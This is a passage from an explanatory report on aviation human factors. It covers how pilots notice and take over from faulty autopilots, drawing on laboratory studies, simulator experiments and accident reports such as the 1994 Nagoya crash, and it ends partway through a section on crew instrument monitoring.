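In the experiment, five student pilots used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched a simulated autopilot do it. The experimenters adjusted the autopilot to track the target about as accurately as the student did. Normally, holding the stick over made the cursor move at a fairly steady speed. After a "failure", it made the cursor mostly accelerate instead. The students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change, and each student faced 30 failures per condition.

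The students noticed the change faster when they controlled the cursor by hand, but they were less accurate. When they had no other task, they caught about 48 percent of the changes by hand and 69 percent when watching, with slightly more false alarms when watching. Wickens and Kessel described the loss of accuracy as slight on a measure that allows for false alarms, and concluded that control by hand was better overall. A mixed result from only five students is a modest basis for the theory, but later experiments in the same series found that people controlling by hand were both faster and more accurate.

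Those later experiments also tested whether the advantage came from the feel of the stick. If it did, a stick with no resistance should have made detection worse. Kessel and Wickens tried one, and Gawron reports that it did not. So either resistance is not the important part of what the hand feels, or the advantage comes from the mental model. Kessel and Wickens also examined whether practice at controlling a system helps people who later monitor it.

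In 1981 the engineer William Rouse suggested a way to reconcile the two sets of results. In his view, controlling a system helps people detect faults if it gives them useful cues and their workload is low enough for them to use those cues, but otherwise it only adds work.

Rouse's suggestion accounts for the main results so far. In the cursor task, a change in the stick's effect directly changed what the hand had to do, and there was little else to attend to. In the landing simulator, flying took a lot of effort, and the deviations were visible on the instruments anyway. In the 1968 study, flying by hand gave the pilot no clue that a flag had appeared on a dial. However, all of these studies came before the suggestion, so fitting their results was a minimum requirement.

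An experiment by Wickens and Kessel shows that "workload" is too simple a term. They gave people a second task, either mental arithmetic or more tracking. Arithmetic made people worse at noticing faults while they watched, but tracking did not. When they were controlling by hand, it was the extra tracking that made them worse at it. A second task therefore interferes when it competes for the abilities the person is using to find the fault. A pilot supervising an autopilot relies on seeing and thinking, so a radio call or a change of runway may interfere more than moving a lever does.

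The early studies also differed in whether the controller adapted to the fault. In Young's experiment, observers watched a display controlled by another person, who adapted to the fault and so removed much of the evidence of it. Ephrath's autopilot did not adapt. A real autopilot can adapt to some faults but not others.

### Vigilance and complacency

Two theories predict, for different reasons, that pilots will monitor an autopilot poorly over long periods. The first concerns vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something that rarely happens. In laboratory tasks, people watching for rare, faint signals tend to detect fewer of them over time, often within the first half hour. Stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock have all improved performance in such experiments, but these methods are of limited practical use to airlines.

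The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge built on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). One irony she describes is that designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the automation is doing it properly. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and the person also loses the practice they would need to take over when the automation fails.

Steve Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested whether airline pilots become less vigilant over time. Sixteen pilots monitored a simulated routine flight in which automation navigated and steered. Among other tasks, they had to call out when the aircraft passed certain altitudes. According to UCSB's *Mission Impossible?*, they missed 25 percent of these crossings but did not get worse the longer they watched.

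Radio calls and other jobs seem to have kept the pilots from tiring by breaking the monotony, but these interruptions also caused some of the misses. When nothing interrupted the pilots, their minds wandered. They were asked at intervals what they were thinking about, and up to half the time they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight.

Missing an autopilot failure is more serious than missing an altitude call, so pilots may well put more effort into noticing failures. Still, the result makes a slow decline in vigilance an unlikely explanation for misses on approach. The approaches in the 1968 study lasted only about five and a half minutes, but distraction and wandering thoughts can cause a miss in much less time.

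The second theory is automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable automatic system less often than the risk warrants. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants did a simple flight simulation on a computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a cursor on target and managed fuel by hand, and were also supposed to catch engine malfunctions that an automatic detection system sometimes missed.

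The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were catching far fewer failures than the others. In a second experiment, monitoring the system was the only task, and people did it very well however reliable the system was. In these experiments, the problem appeared only when people had other tasks and the system's constant reliability gave them no reason to keep checking it.

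Gawron summarises the figures from a later review by Parasuraman and others. People detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did that task by hand alongside the other two tasks, but less than 40 percent when they supervised the automatic system instead. Pilots did better, but detected less than 60 percent. Detection also fell as the automation became more reliable.

"Complacency" may not be the right word for this. The experiment counted missed failures, and a person can look at a gauge without registering what it shows. Looking less often at a system that is nearly always right is also sensible when other tasks need attention. It becomes a fault only if the person looks too rarely given how serious a miss would be, and a low detection rate alone does not show that.

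However, conditions on an airline approach resemble those in which the experiment's participants detected failures poorly. Both pilots have other tasks, and the autopilot's reliability is steady and far higher than in any of these studies. Reproducing the rate of unsuccessful automatic landings in Norden's article would require each pilot to fly well over a hundred approaches per failure. If detection keeps falling as reliability rises, pilots on ordinary flights will notice a smaller share of failures than the laboratory figures suggest. On the other hand, airline pilots have much more training than the experiment's participants and much more to lose.

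### Faults that the autopilot hides

An autopilot can also hide a problem by working correctly, which is called masking. For example, it can compensate for a build-up of ice until it reaches its limit.

van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, describes a well-known case. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot stayed on and steered against the resulting roll while the aircraft slowed down. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

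The FAA acknowledges the problem in its autopilot circular. It does not require the autopilot to disconnect in such conditions, because the autopilot may be helping the crew considerably, but it asks designers to consider what the autopilot could be hiding. Separate guidance for small aircraft advises pilots to consider switching the autopilot off when they can see ice on the airframe.

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, tested private and professional pilots on obvious, subtle and masked faults. They used a simulator of the Piper Malibu, a single-engine light aircraft, and told the pilots that the study was about routine autopilot use. In the first of two experiments, originally reported in 1996, 29 pilots encountered four faults roughly 15 minutes apart. The table shows how long they took to disconnect the autopilot after three of the faults. Some disconnected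 it immediately, while others first flew against it by hand, often to find out what was wrong.

| Fault | Mean time, pilots who simply disconnected | Mean time, pilots who first overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Roll at 6 degrees per second | 5.9 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Roll at 1 degree per second | 11.7 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Pitch drift at 0.2 degrees per second | 17.7 seconds | 46.2 seconds |

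Pilots took longer to disconnect the autopilot when the fault developed more slowly, but their choice of strategy affected the time more. Pilots in the right-hand column must have noticed the problem well before they disconnected, so their times reflect indecision more than detection. Three other pilots never figured out the pitch drift and kept flying against the engaged autopilot.

Even the 5.9 seconds for the most obvious of these faults is longer than the four seconds that certification tests typically allowed for noticing and reacting. In the second experiment, 24 pilots faced a faster roll of 12 to 15 degrees per second. Half of them responded within about 3.1 seconds, and all did within 4.9. The certification figure is reasonable for a violent fault but too short for a gentle one. Beringer and Harris recommended a longer allowance for subtle faults. They added that FAA test staff knew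 of autopilots with faults that the test pilot had not noticed until somebody pointed them out, and that those autopilots failed certification.

The second experiment also included a masked fault. A motor drove the pitch trim steadily nose-down. At first the autopilot held the nose up, so little seemed to happen. Once the trim overpowered the autopilot, the nose dropped quickly. Disconnecting the autopilot did not stop the trim motor, which kept running until the pilot pulled its circuit breaker.

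Half the pilots took some action within about six seconds, but the median time to pull the breaker was 16 seconds. Thirteen of the 24 did not recover, and the experimenters stopped their simulations when the aircraft neared the ground in a steep descent or exceeded its speed limit. Half of the pilots had a warning tone, which made no visible difference. Seven of the 13 pilots who did not recover had the tone, though they may not all have heard it. In the first experiment, two pilots never noticed it, possibly because of hearing loss.

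This was deliberately a worst case, because the real autopilot the researchers based their simulation on disconnects itself when the trim runs away. The result is still a good reason not to measure recognition alone, since most of these pilots reacted to something in time but did not take the one action that would have stopped the runaway.

### Hands on the controls

In aircraft with back-driven controls, a pilot guarding the controls can feel one sign of a masked fault. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether this helps.

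Twenty licensed pilots, about half of them captains, flew a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. It represented a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers, and the researchers had added back-driven controls. They told the pilots that the experiment was a check of the simulator's realism. Each pilot flew alone but talked as if to a co-pilot, so the researchers could time the first remark that something was wrong.

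The pilots faced two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. Four other flights, two with different faults and two with none, made the pattern harder to guess.

In the first problem, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. A gauge showed the drop almost immediately. On autopilot, the aircraft held its heading while the wheel gradually turned 30 degrees to the right. In the second problem, which no instrument showed, ice made the elevator less effective and the nose tended to rise. The autopilot countered this by pushing the column forward until, after 92 seconds, the column could go no further and the aircraft began to stall.

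| Problem | Flown by | Mean time to notice | Standard deviation | Most common first clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | 9.2 seconds | Engine gauge (13 of 20) |
| Engine failure | Hand | 20.8 seconds | 7.6 seconds | Aircraft's movement (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | 15.0 seconds | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | Hand | 69.8 seconds | 15.1 seconds | Nose tending to rise (20 of 20) |

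The standard deviations come from van den Eijkel's thesis on the same experiment. Pilots noticed the engine failure no sooner when flying by hand than when the autopilot was flying. They noticed icing about eight seconds sooner by hand, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

This is a fairer test of Rouse's idea than the studies the idea was meant to explain, and it partly supports the idea. The cues to icing came through the controls, so flying by hand probably helped pilots notice it. Pilots flying by hand also had a strong cue to the engine failure, since they had to correct the roll and yaw, but they noticed it no faster than the pilots on autopilot. Those on autopilot had more time to look at the engine gauges and found the fault there, except for five who noticed the falling airspeed instead, perhaps because the simulated aircraft had no autothrottle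 and they were setting the power themselves. The benefit of flying by hand therefore also depends on whether a pilot with attention to spare could notice the failure some other way.

Flying by hand did not ensure that pilots noticed the icing early either. Two of the 20 pilots noticed it only as the aircraft began to stall, apparently because they had been pushing or trimming the nose down without realising it. Wickens and Kessel had described this weakness in the mental-model theory in 1977, that a person who adapts smoothly to a fault can mask it just as an autopilot can.

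The clearest result concerns hand position. During the icing flight on autopilot, 13 pilots had their hands on the column and seven did not.

| Hands during icing on autopilot | Noticed before the stall | Noticed at the stall |
|---|---|---|
| On the column | 11 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Off the column | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Pilots holding the column noticed the problem 23 seconds earlier than the others, at a median of 69 seconds rather than 92 (p = 0.008). The stall began at 92 seconds. The gap might have been wider if the ice had built up more slowly, and an earlier stall would have narrowed it. The counts in the table are therefore more informative than the times.

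The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column might have noticed sooner anyway, perhaps because they were more attentive or worked for stricter airlines. Some said that their employer recommends keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet. An experiment that told half the pilots to hold the column and half not to would show whether holding it helps, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published such an experiment or repeated this one.

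The engine failure shows that holding the controls is not enough either. About two thirds of the pilots had their hands on the column during that flight too, and the wheel was turning, but none of them named its movement as the first clue. Most had probably seen the gauge before the wheel moved far. A pilot may feel a control move but not think it significant until other signs are missing.

These pilots also did not normally fly a Seneca, and they may have been unsure how much its column ought to move. The aircraft had no trim indicator, and several of them missed having one. In an airliner, an engine failure or an approaching stall would set off alerts. On the other hand, pilots in a simulator are likely to be more watchful than on a routine flight, and eight of the 20 still failed to notice the column moving all the way forward over a minute and a half.

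That last figure supports the FAA's current rule that control movement alone does not count as recognition. A manufacturer that assumed pilots would recognise the icing from the column, as the 1968 circular might have allowed, would have been wrong about 40 percent of this group. Yet all 12 pilots who noticed before the stall did so because of the column. Guarding back-driven controls is therefore worth doing, but a safety case should not depend on it.

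The sidesticks on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical link to the control surfaces, do not move when the autopilot steers. A pilot guarding one can take over quickly but cannot feel how large the autopilot's inputs are. Van den Eijkel and colleagues note that newer aircraft increasingly have such controls.

The Delft experiment had no condition with a fixed stick, so it did not measure how much the loss of stick movement matters. In its icing flight, the movement was the only sign before the stall, but an airliner has other displays and automatic protections. The engine failure suggests that these can make up for the missing movement, since pilots found the failure as quickly from a gauge as others did from the feel of the aircraft. With a fixed sidestick, it is therefore more important that the displays show when the autopilot is nearing the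 limit of its control, and that an alert draws the pilot's attention to this in time.

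## Taking over from the autopilot

After noticing a fault, the pilot has to decide whether to continue the approach. The pilot also has to disconnect the system causing the trouble, hold the aircraft steady as the autopilot disengages, and fly by hand, and the two pilots have to agree on who is flying. On an approach they may have only a few seconds for all of this, and an error at one step makes the next step harder.

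### The steps of a takeover

Whether to go around depends on the height, the visibility and what has failed. A pilot may be able to land by hand in clear weather, but not on a Category III approach in a 737. If the autopilot still works, the pilot can go around without taking over by pressing a switch on the thrust levers and letting the autopilot fly the climb. It is dangerous to keep trying to rescue an approach while the aircraft becomes harder to control.

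Pressing the autopilot or autothrottle disconnect button does not necessarily cancel the active mode. On the Airbus A300-600, the flight director stays in its current mode when the autopilot disengages, and a pilot who switches the autopilot back on may return to that mode.

Pilots can also be wrong about whether the autopilot is on. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on a crash at Nagoya describes two earlier incidents. In 1985, the crew of an A300-600 pushed on the control column to continue a descent, evidently believing that the autopilot was off when it was on. At Helsinki in 1989, another A300 crew were convinced for several seconds that the autopilot was still on after it had disengaged.

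Once the autopilot is off, the pilot has to set a safe pitch attitude and enough thrust, which affect each other. On aircraft with engines under the wings, adding thrust pushes the nose up, so a pilot who goes around by hand may have to push forward on the column while the aircraft accelerates.

If the pilot monitoring takes over, the crew need an explicit handover. Otherwise both pilots may move the controls, or the new pilot flying may start without knowing what the other has felt and tried.

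### Out-of-trim forces

The pilot or autopilot uses the elevators for quick pitch corrections. For a lasting change, they tilt the whole stabilizer, to which the elevators are attached, so that the elevators can return to neutral. This is called trimming, and it saves the pilot from having to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose in place.

An engaged autopilot trims the aircraft. It can also hide a wrongly set stabilizer by holding the elevators against it, so the pilots don't feel the force until the autopilot disengages.

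In December 2002, an A300-600 was climbing out of Munich on a short domestic flight when a broken connection and a software error caused its stabilizer to start moving slowly nose-down. According to *Autopilot malfunction, Serious incident occurring on December 3, 2002 near Munich* (2002), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, the nose began to drop after about 60 seconds. The crew disconnected the autopilot about 40 seconds later.

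The column jumped forward, and the copilot, who had more than 3,200 hours on the type, briefly lost control. Holding the aircraft took great force until the electric trim had brought the stabilizer back, about ten seconds later. The aircraft lost 1,000 feet and exceeded its speed limit, and one crew member fell and was slightly injured. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault three times. Each time, they disconnected the autopilot after about 80 seconds, and the aircraft kept climbing.

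The airline's procedure for this fault starts with holding the control wheel and the trim wheel firmly before disconnecting the autopilot. A pilot guarding the controls has already done part of this.

### Pushing against an engaged autopilot

The trim system at Munich was faulty, but a pilot can produce the same result on a working aircraft by pushing on the column while the autopilot is commanding a climb.

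On the A300 and A310 of the early 1990s, a push of about 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the landing and go-around modes. In those two modes, a pilot who pushed harder could move the elevators while the autopilot stayed on. Airbus provided this override so that pilots could overcome a faulty autopilot, but it did not stop the automatic trim. When the pilot pushed the elevators nose-down, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer nose-up to return to its programmed path.

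At first the stabilizer and elevator movements roughly cancel, so the pilot notices little except a heavier control column. But the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone. As the stabilizer nears its limit, the elevators can no longer hold the nose down, and extra thrust makes the imbalance worse.

This happened to an Interflug A310 at Moscow on 11 February 1991. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, air traffic control told the crew to go around, and they selected go-around mode at about 1,275 feet. The pilot thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed forward. The stabilizer moved to 12 degrees nose-up while the elevators moved to 14 degrees nose-down.

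The autopilot then changed mode as it neared the selected altitude. In the new mode, the pilot's push did disconnect it, which left the aircraft badly out of trim with high thrust. The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the airspeed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled at about 4,300 feet, dived to about 1,400 feet and climbed steeply again. It went through four such cycles, during which the crew believed the autopilot was still on. They recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the nose-down trim. Nobody was hurt.

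Three years later, on 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140 was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. The times below come from the Japanese report.

| Seconds after the lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust increases at about 1,070 feet, and the aircraft levels off above the glideslope |
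| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode while the first officer is pushing the column |
| 31 | The stabilizer reaches its nose-up limit |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, but the stabilizer stays where it is |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection adds thrust, which pushes the nose up |
| 58 | The captain takes control |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies go-around thrust |
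| 86 | The aircraft, now stalled, peaks at about 1,730 feet and begins to dive |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The crew knew early on that something was wrong. Within seconds, the captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever, and twice more pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode, while still telling him to push. The crew seem to have tried to select landing mode, but they would have had to select other modes first to leave go-around mode.

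The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish why the captain thought pushing would work. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought the first officer had cancelled the mode. He may also have expected that he could override the autopilots, as he remembered from flying the Boeing 747. This last possibility suggests that experience on the particular type matters, because a habit that works on one aircraft can be dangerous on another.

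The handover also came late. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the first officer reported that he still could not push the nose down. Until then, the captain had not felt how heavy the column was. He pushed it fully forward but used the trim only intermittently, apparently unaware of the stabilizer's position. The Moscow crew had been just as confused but had several thousand feet in which to recover.

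### Design changes after Nagoya

In June 1993 Airbus had already offered airlines a partial remedy, a modification that made a 15-kilogram push disconnect the autopilot in landing and go-around modes above 400 feet. Overriding the autopilot nose-down took about 20 kilograms, so the modified autopilot should have disconnected before the first officer could override it. But Airbus had classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines was waiting to install it until the flight control computers needed repair.

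French regulators made the modification compulsory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months. The FAA followed in November and allowed 60 days.

The modification left a gap below 400 feet. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs there and that the forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB (1994) was concerned that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit. The Nagoya figures support this concern, because the stabilizer took about 18 seconds to reach its limit and an aircraft on a normal approach takes over 30 seconds to descend the last 400 feet.

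The NTSB also compared the Airbus design with Boeing and Douglas aircraft, whose pilots could disconnect the autopilot with various inputs at any height. It wanted a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moved. The A300 made a sound when the pilot trimmed with the switches but not during automatic trimming, and a pilot looking ahead could not see the trim wheels. The NTSB thought either an automatic disconnection or an alert would probably have prevented the accident.

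Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended better training, but argued that routine training could prepare crews only so far for rare, high-stress situations and that designers should allow for how people think in an emergency. The accident also led to an FAA study of cockpit automation. According to *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 18/2006* (2006), from the European aviation regulator EASA, that study prompted the present rule that overriding an autopilot must not create an unsafe condition.

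### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a loud alarm, and may make a pilot freeze or jerk the controls for a moment. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and can occur without any noise. Recovering from surprise may take much longer, because the pilot has to find a new explanation for what the aircraft is doing. The captain at Nagoya was still asking about landing mode shortly before taking control.

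Experiments can separate the effect of surprise from a lack of skill by giving the same pilots the same problem with and without warning. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, did this with 18 airline pilots, using events that pilots practise regularly, such as a stall and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar training format, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events were unexpected.

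*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) reports a similar result for 20 pilots recovering from a stall. The pilots had practised the recovery beforehand but had more trouble following its steps when the stall surprised them. These studies are small, but their results consistently suggest that passing a predictable simulator check is weak evidence of how a pilot will handle a surprise.

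Knowledge of the system may help pilots work out what is wrong, which is the slower part of taking over. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) gave ten A330 crews a fuel leak hidden by failures in the automatic fuel system. Crews did better if they understood the system and its procedures well and trusted the automation appropriately. Every crew met the failure unexpectedly, so the experiment did not measure the effect of surprise. The crews also had far longer to think than a pilot on final approach would have.

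### Which flying skills fade

Taking over also depends on skills that airline pilots seldom use. In 2014 the NASA group behind the 18-pilot experiment published a test of these skills, in which 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it at least sometimes.

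Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft remained fairly good. On approaches without either aid, one of the 16 pilots strayed fully off the localizer scale and two off the glideslope scale, and they promptly went around. Go-arounds were harder, and when flying them by hand, pilots missed 14 of 64 speed targets by more than 10 knots.

The pilots were weaker at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to begin a go-around, and three descended below the minimum height.

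The experimenters also disabled the warnings for several instrument failures. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. The pilots could tell there was a problem but often did not work out the cause in time to avoid the consequences.

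Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings. The researchers suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The study had 16 pilots and no earlier measurements of their skill, so the correlation cannot show that inattention caused the decline.

Other research has found more decline in hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an ILS approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the beams less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or hours on the aircraft type.

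The two results are compatible. The NASA experiment counted only large errors, such as a pointer at full deflection, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviations, which show smaller losses of skill. A somewhat rusty pilot can probably still fly a safe approach from 1,000 feet, but has less room for the same imprecision close to the ground with the aircraft out of trim.

### Disconnecting or choosing a simpler mode

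If the autopilot is working but doing the wrong thing, the pilot may not need to disconnect it and can instead select a simpler mode, such as holding a heading or a rate of descent. This leaves the pilot free to think, which the NASA results suggest is what pilots most need help with. Modern autopilots can also keep working through serious failures. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, quotes a Boeing test pilot who said that the 787's autopilot stays on even if both engines fail.

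Selecting another mode would have been one way to solve the problem at Moscow. After Nagoya, Airbus advised crews to leave go-around mode either by disconnecting the autopilot or by choosing a different mode. Changing modes works only if the pilot knows which mode is active and how to change it. The Nagoya crew knew which mode was active but apparently not how to change it, and the stabilizer reached its limit while they were trying.

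Disconnecting the autopilot early requires less understanding of the malfunction. It stops the autopilot from trimming further, whatever the cause, and makes clear that a human is flying. The Munich incidents suggest that an early response can matter a lot, since the crew who waited about 20 seconds longer had a much worse upset. However, disconnecting suddenly increases the pilot's workload and may require the pilot to hold a heavy control force.

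The case for disconnecting the autopilot is stronger near the ground, because there is little time to diagnose a mode problem. Higher up, a pilot who has identified a wrong mode and is not pushing against the autopilot is often better off selecting a simpler mode. At any altitude, a pilot who finds the column unexpectedly heavy should disconnect and trim instead of pushing harder.

Some airlines have made this choice harder by telling pilots to use as much automation as possible. At a pilots' union forum reported by Rosenkrans, an audience member objected that airlines expect pilots to take over manually when systems fail, yet normally require automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. Helena Reidemar, the union's director of human factors, said a policy of maximum automation was no longer sufficient.

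### Training for surprise and manual flight

A change in stall training is directly relevant to the Nagoya crash. Pilots used to learn to add thrust and lose as little height as possible. The FAA now recommends that they first disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, then lower the nose, using nose-down trim if necessary, and then add thrust carefully, because thrust can push the nose back up.

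Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and upsets, and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management encourages airlines to let pilots practise manual flight in normal operations too.

More practice may not be enough if pilots always know what is coming. In the 2014 NASA experiment, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues compared two groups of ten pilots. One group practised handling malfunctions in a predictable order, and the other in varied and unpredictable scenarios. The group with varied training did better in a later test with an unexpected problem. The study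 was small and used only a simulator, but airlines could vary the scenarios in their existing training at little cost.

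## Experienced and inexperienced pilots compared

Suppose an airliner on autopilot is following the glideslope with too little thrust and losing speed, as an A320 did at Muscat. An inexperienced pilot might fail to respond for several reasons. They may not know the aircraft's normal nose angle and thrust, so nothing looks odd. They may check the airspeed too rarely, or be too busy with a checklist to check it at all. They may read the autothrottle mode correctly without knowing that nothing is controlling the speed in that mode. Or they may see the speed falling and say nothing because they assume the automation or the captain has it under control.

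A newcomer can be a student pilot or a captain with 10,000 flight hours who has just moved to another aircraft type. The rule for high-minimums captains concerns the second kind of newcomer, but most researchers have compared professionals with students or with people who have never flown. Experiments on airline pilots who differ only in their time on type are hard to find, so the evidence about captains new to a type is mostly indirect.

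### Practice by hand before monitoring

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether people monitor a system better if they have first controlled it by hand. They used the cursor task from their 1977 experiment, in which people had to notice when the cursor began to behave differently. Every student in the 1977 experiment had both controlled and monitored the cursor, so controlling it by hand could have improved their monitoring. This time the researchers divided 18 students into three groups.

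| Group | First three days | Next three days |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control first | Controlled by hand | Monitored |
| Monitoring first | Monitored | Controlled by hand |
| Monitoring only | Monitored | Monitored |

Each three-day block had one day of training and two of testing, according to *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens's conference report on the experiment. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained about five changes. The students had about six seconds to detect each change and learned their results after every trial.

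Students who had first controlled the cursor by hand were better at monitoring than students who were monitoring for the first time. Three days of monitoring practice gave no such advantage. The hand-trained students also relied on different cues to detect the changes. Any advantage that monitoring practice gave in hand control had disappeared by the second day of testing.

Each group had only six students. The statistical test compared the hand-trained students with first-time monitors, who had spent fewer days in the laboratory. The conclusion that hand control made the difference therefore depends on the monitoring-only group, which had the extra days and did not improve. The significant benefit also came from trials in which monitoring was the only task, whereas pilots on an approach have several tasks.

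How far the result applies to flying depends on the fault. The students had to notice a change in how the cursor responded to the stick, which practice with the stick teaches. A pilot who has flown the type by hand may recognise that ice is changing how the aircraft handles, or that the nose is too high for the speed. Hand-flying experience is less likely to help a pilot notice a false glideslope signal or a wrong mode, because the aircraft still handles normally.

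The experiment supports requiring practice by hand more than requiring a number of hours. An hour on autopilot counts as much toward a pilot's total as an hour of flying by hand, but only practice by hand helped these students monitor later.

### Where novices and experts look

*Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021) used eye-tracking cameras to compare how efficiently 16 airline pilots and 16 novices scanned the instruments. The pilots averaged about 4,300 flight hours. The novices came from an aerospace engineering school and had never flown a real aircraft. Everyone made three landings by hand in a simulator resembling an A320. During two of them, they also had to call out the distance to the runway at set intervals.

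| Average per landing | Airline pilots | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each look at an instrument or outside | 1.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Number of looks | 188 | 138 |
| Distance calls missed, in landings with that task | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The pilots took in the information they needed more quickly, so they could check more places in the same time. The missed calls are the most direct evidence that novices have less attention to spare. When the calls were most frequent, the novices also strayed nearly three times as far from the target speed as the pilots.

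Experts and novices also divide their attention between instruments differently. In *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025), experts spent 13 percent of their time looking at the vertical speed indicator and 9 percent at the airspeed indicator, while novices spent about 5 percent on each. Novices seemed to spend more time on the attitude indicator, 31 percent against 25, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. A pilot who rarely checks the airspeed would be slow to notice the low-thrust approach.

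How long a pilot looks at each instrument is only part of the skill of instrument flying. Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, had 36 pilots fly an ILS approach by hand in a simulated Cessna 172, without a flight director and in poor visibility. They compared the 22 who flew accurately enough to pass with the 14 who did not. On the final descent, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they divided their time among the instruments.

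The successful and unsuccessful pilots did differ in the order in which they looked at the instruments. The successful pilots' most common pattern was to look from the attitude indicator to the altitude and vertical speed display and back. They did this about 48 times each during the approach, compared with about 20 for the unsuccessful pilots. A pilot who returns to the attitude indicator after each check can relate what the aircraft is doing to where its nose is pointing. However, Fu and colleagues present these patterns as ideas for further testing, because they had not predicted which patterns would matter and a pilot who is already off course may have to scan the instruments differently.

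Experts seem to adapt their scan to the conditions, and these results do not identify a single expert scan that an instructor could teach. Lounis and colleagues found that experts' scans were more varied than novices', whereas the successful pilots in the Cessna had more compact ones. *Cognition in the cockpit* describes novices as focusing too narrowly on the instruments while experts also use what they can see outside. In the Cessna experiment, however, the unsuccessful pilots looked outside more, at a stage when there was nothing useful to see.

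A captain moving to a new type probably already has some instrument scan. Casner, Geven and colleagues found that scanning skills last fairly well in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the NASA study of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots. The captain may still need time to learn where the new aircraft displays things and which readings are normal, but the large gap between airline pilots and people who have never flown probably makes this problem look bigger than it is.

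### How the autopilot changes what crews watch

The pilots in the landing and Cessna experiments were flying by hand, and a pilot looks at different things when the autopilot is on. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) put 17 Boeing 737 crews from two UK airlines in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot took both roles, with and without the autopilot, on a busy arrival at London Heathrow. Jarvis measured where 32 of the 34 pilots looked for 375 seconds, ending about a minute before the aircraft reached the localizer.

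| Average time spent looking | By hand | On autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, at the attitude display | 213 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring, at the attitude display | 58 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Pilot flying, at the navigation display | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring, at the navigation display | 36 seconds | 50 seconds |

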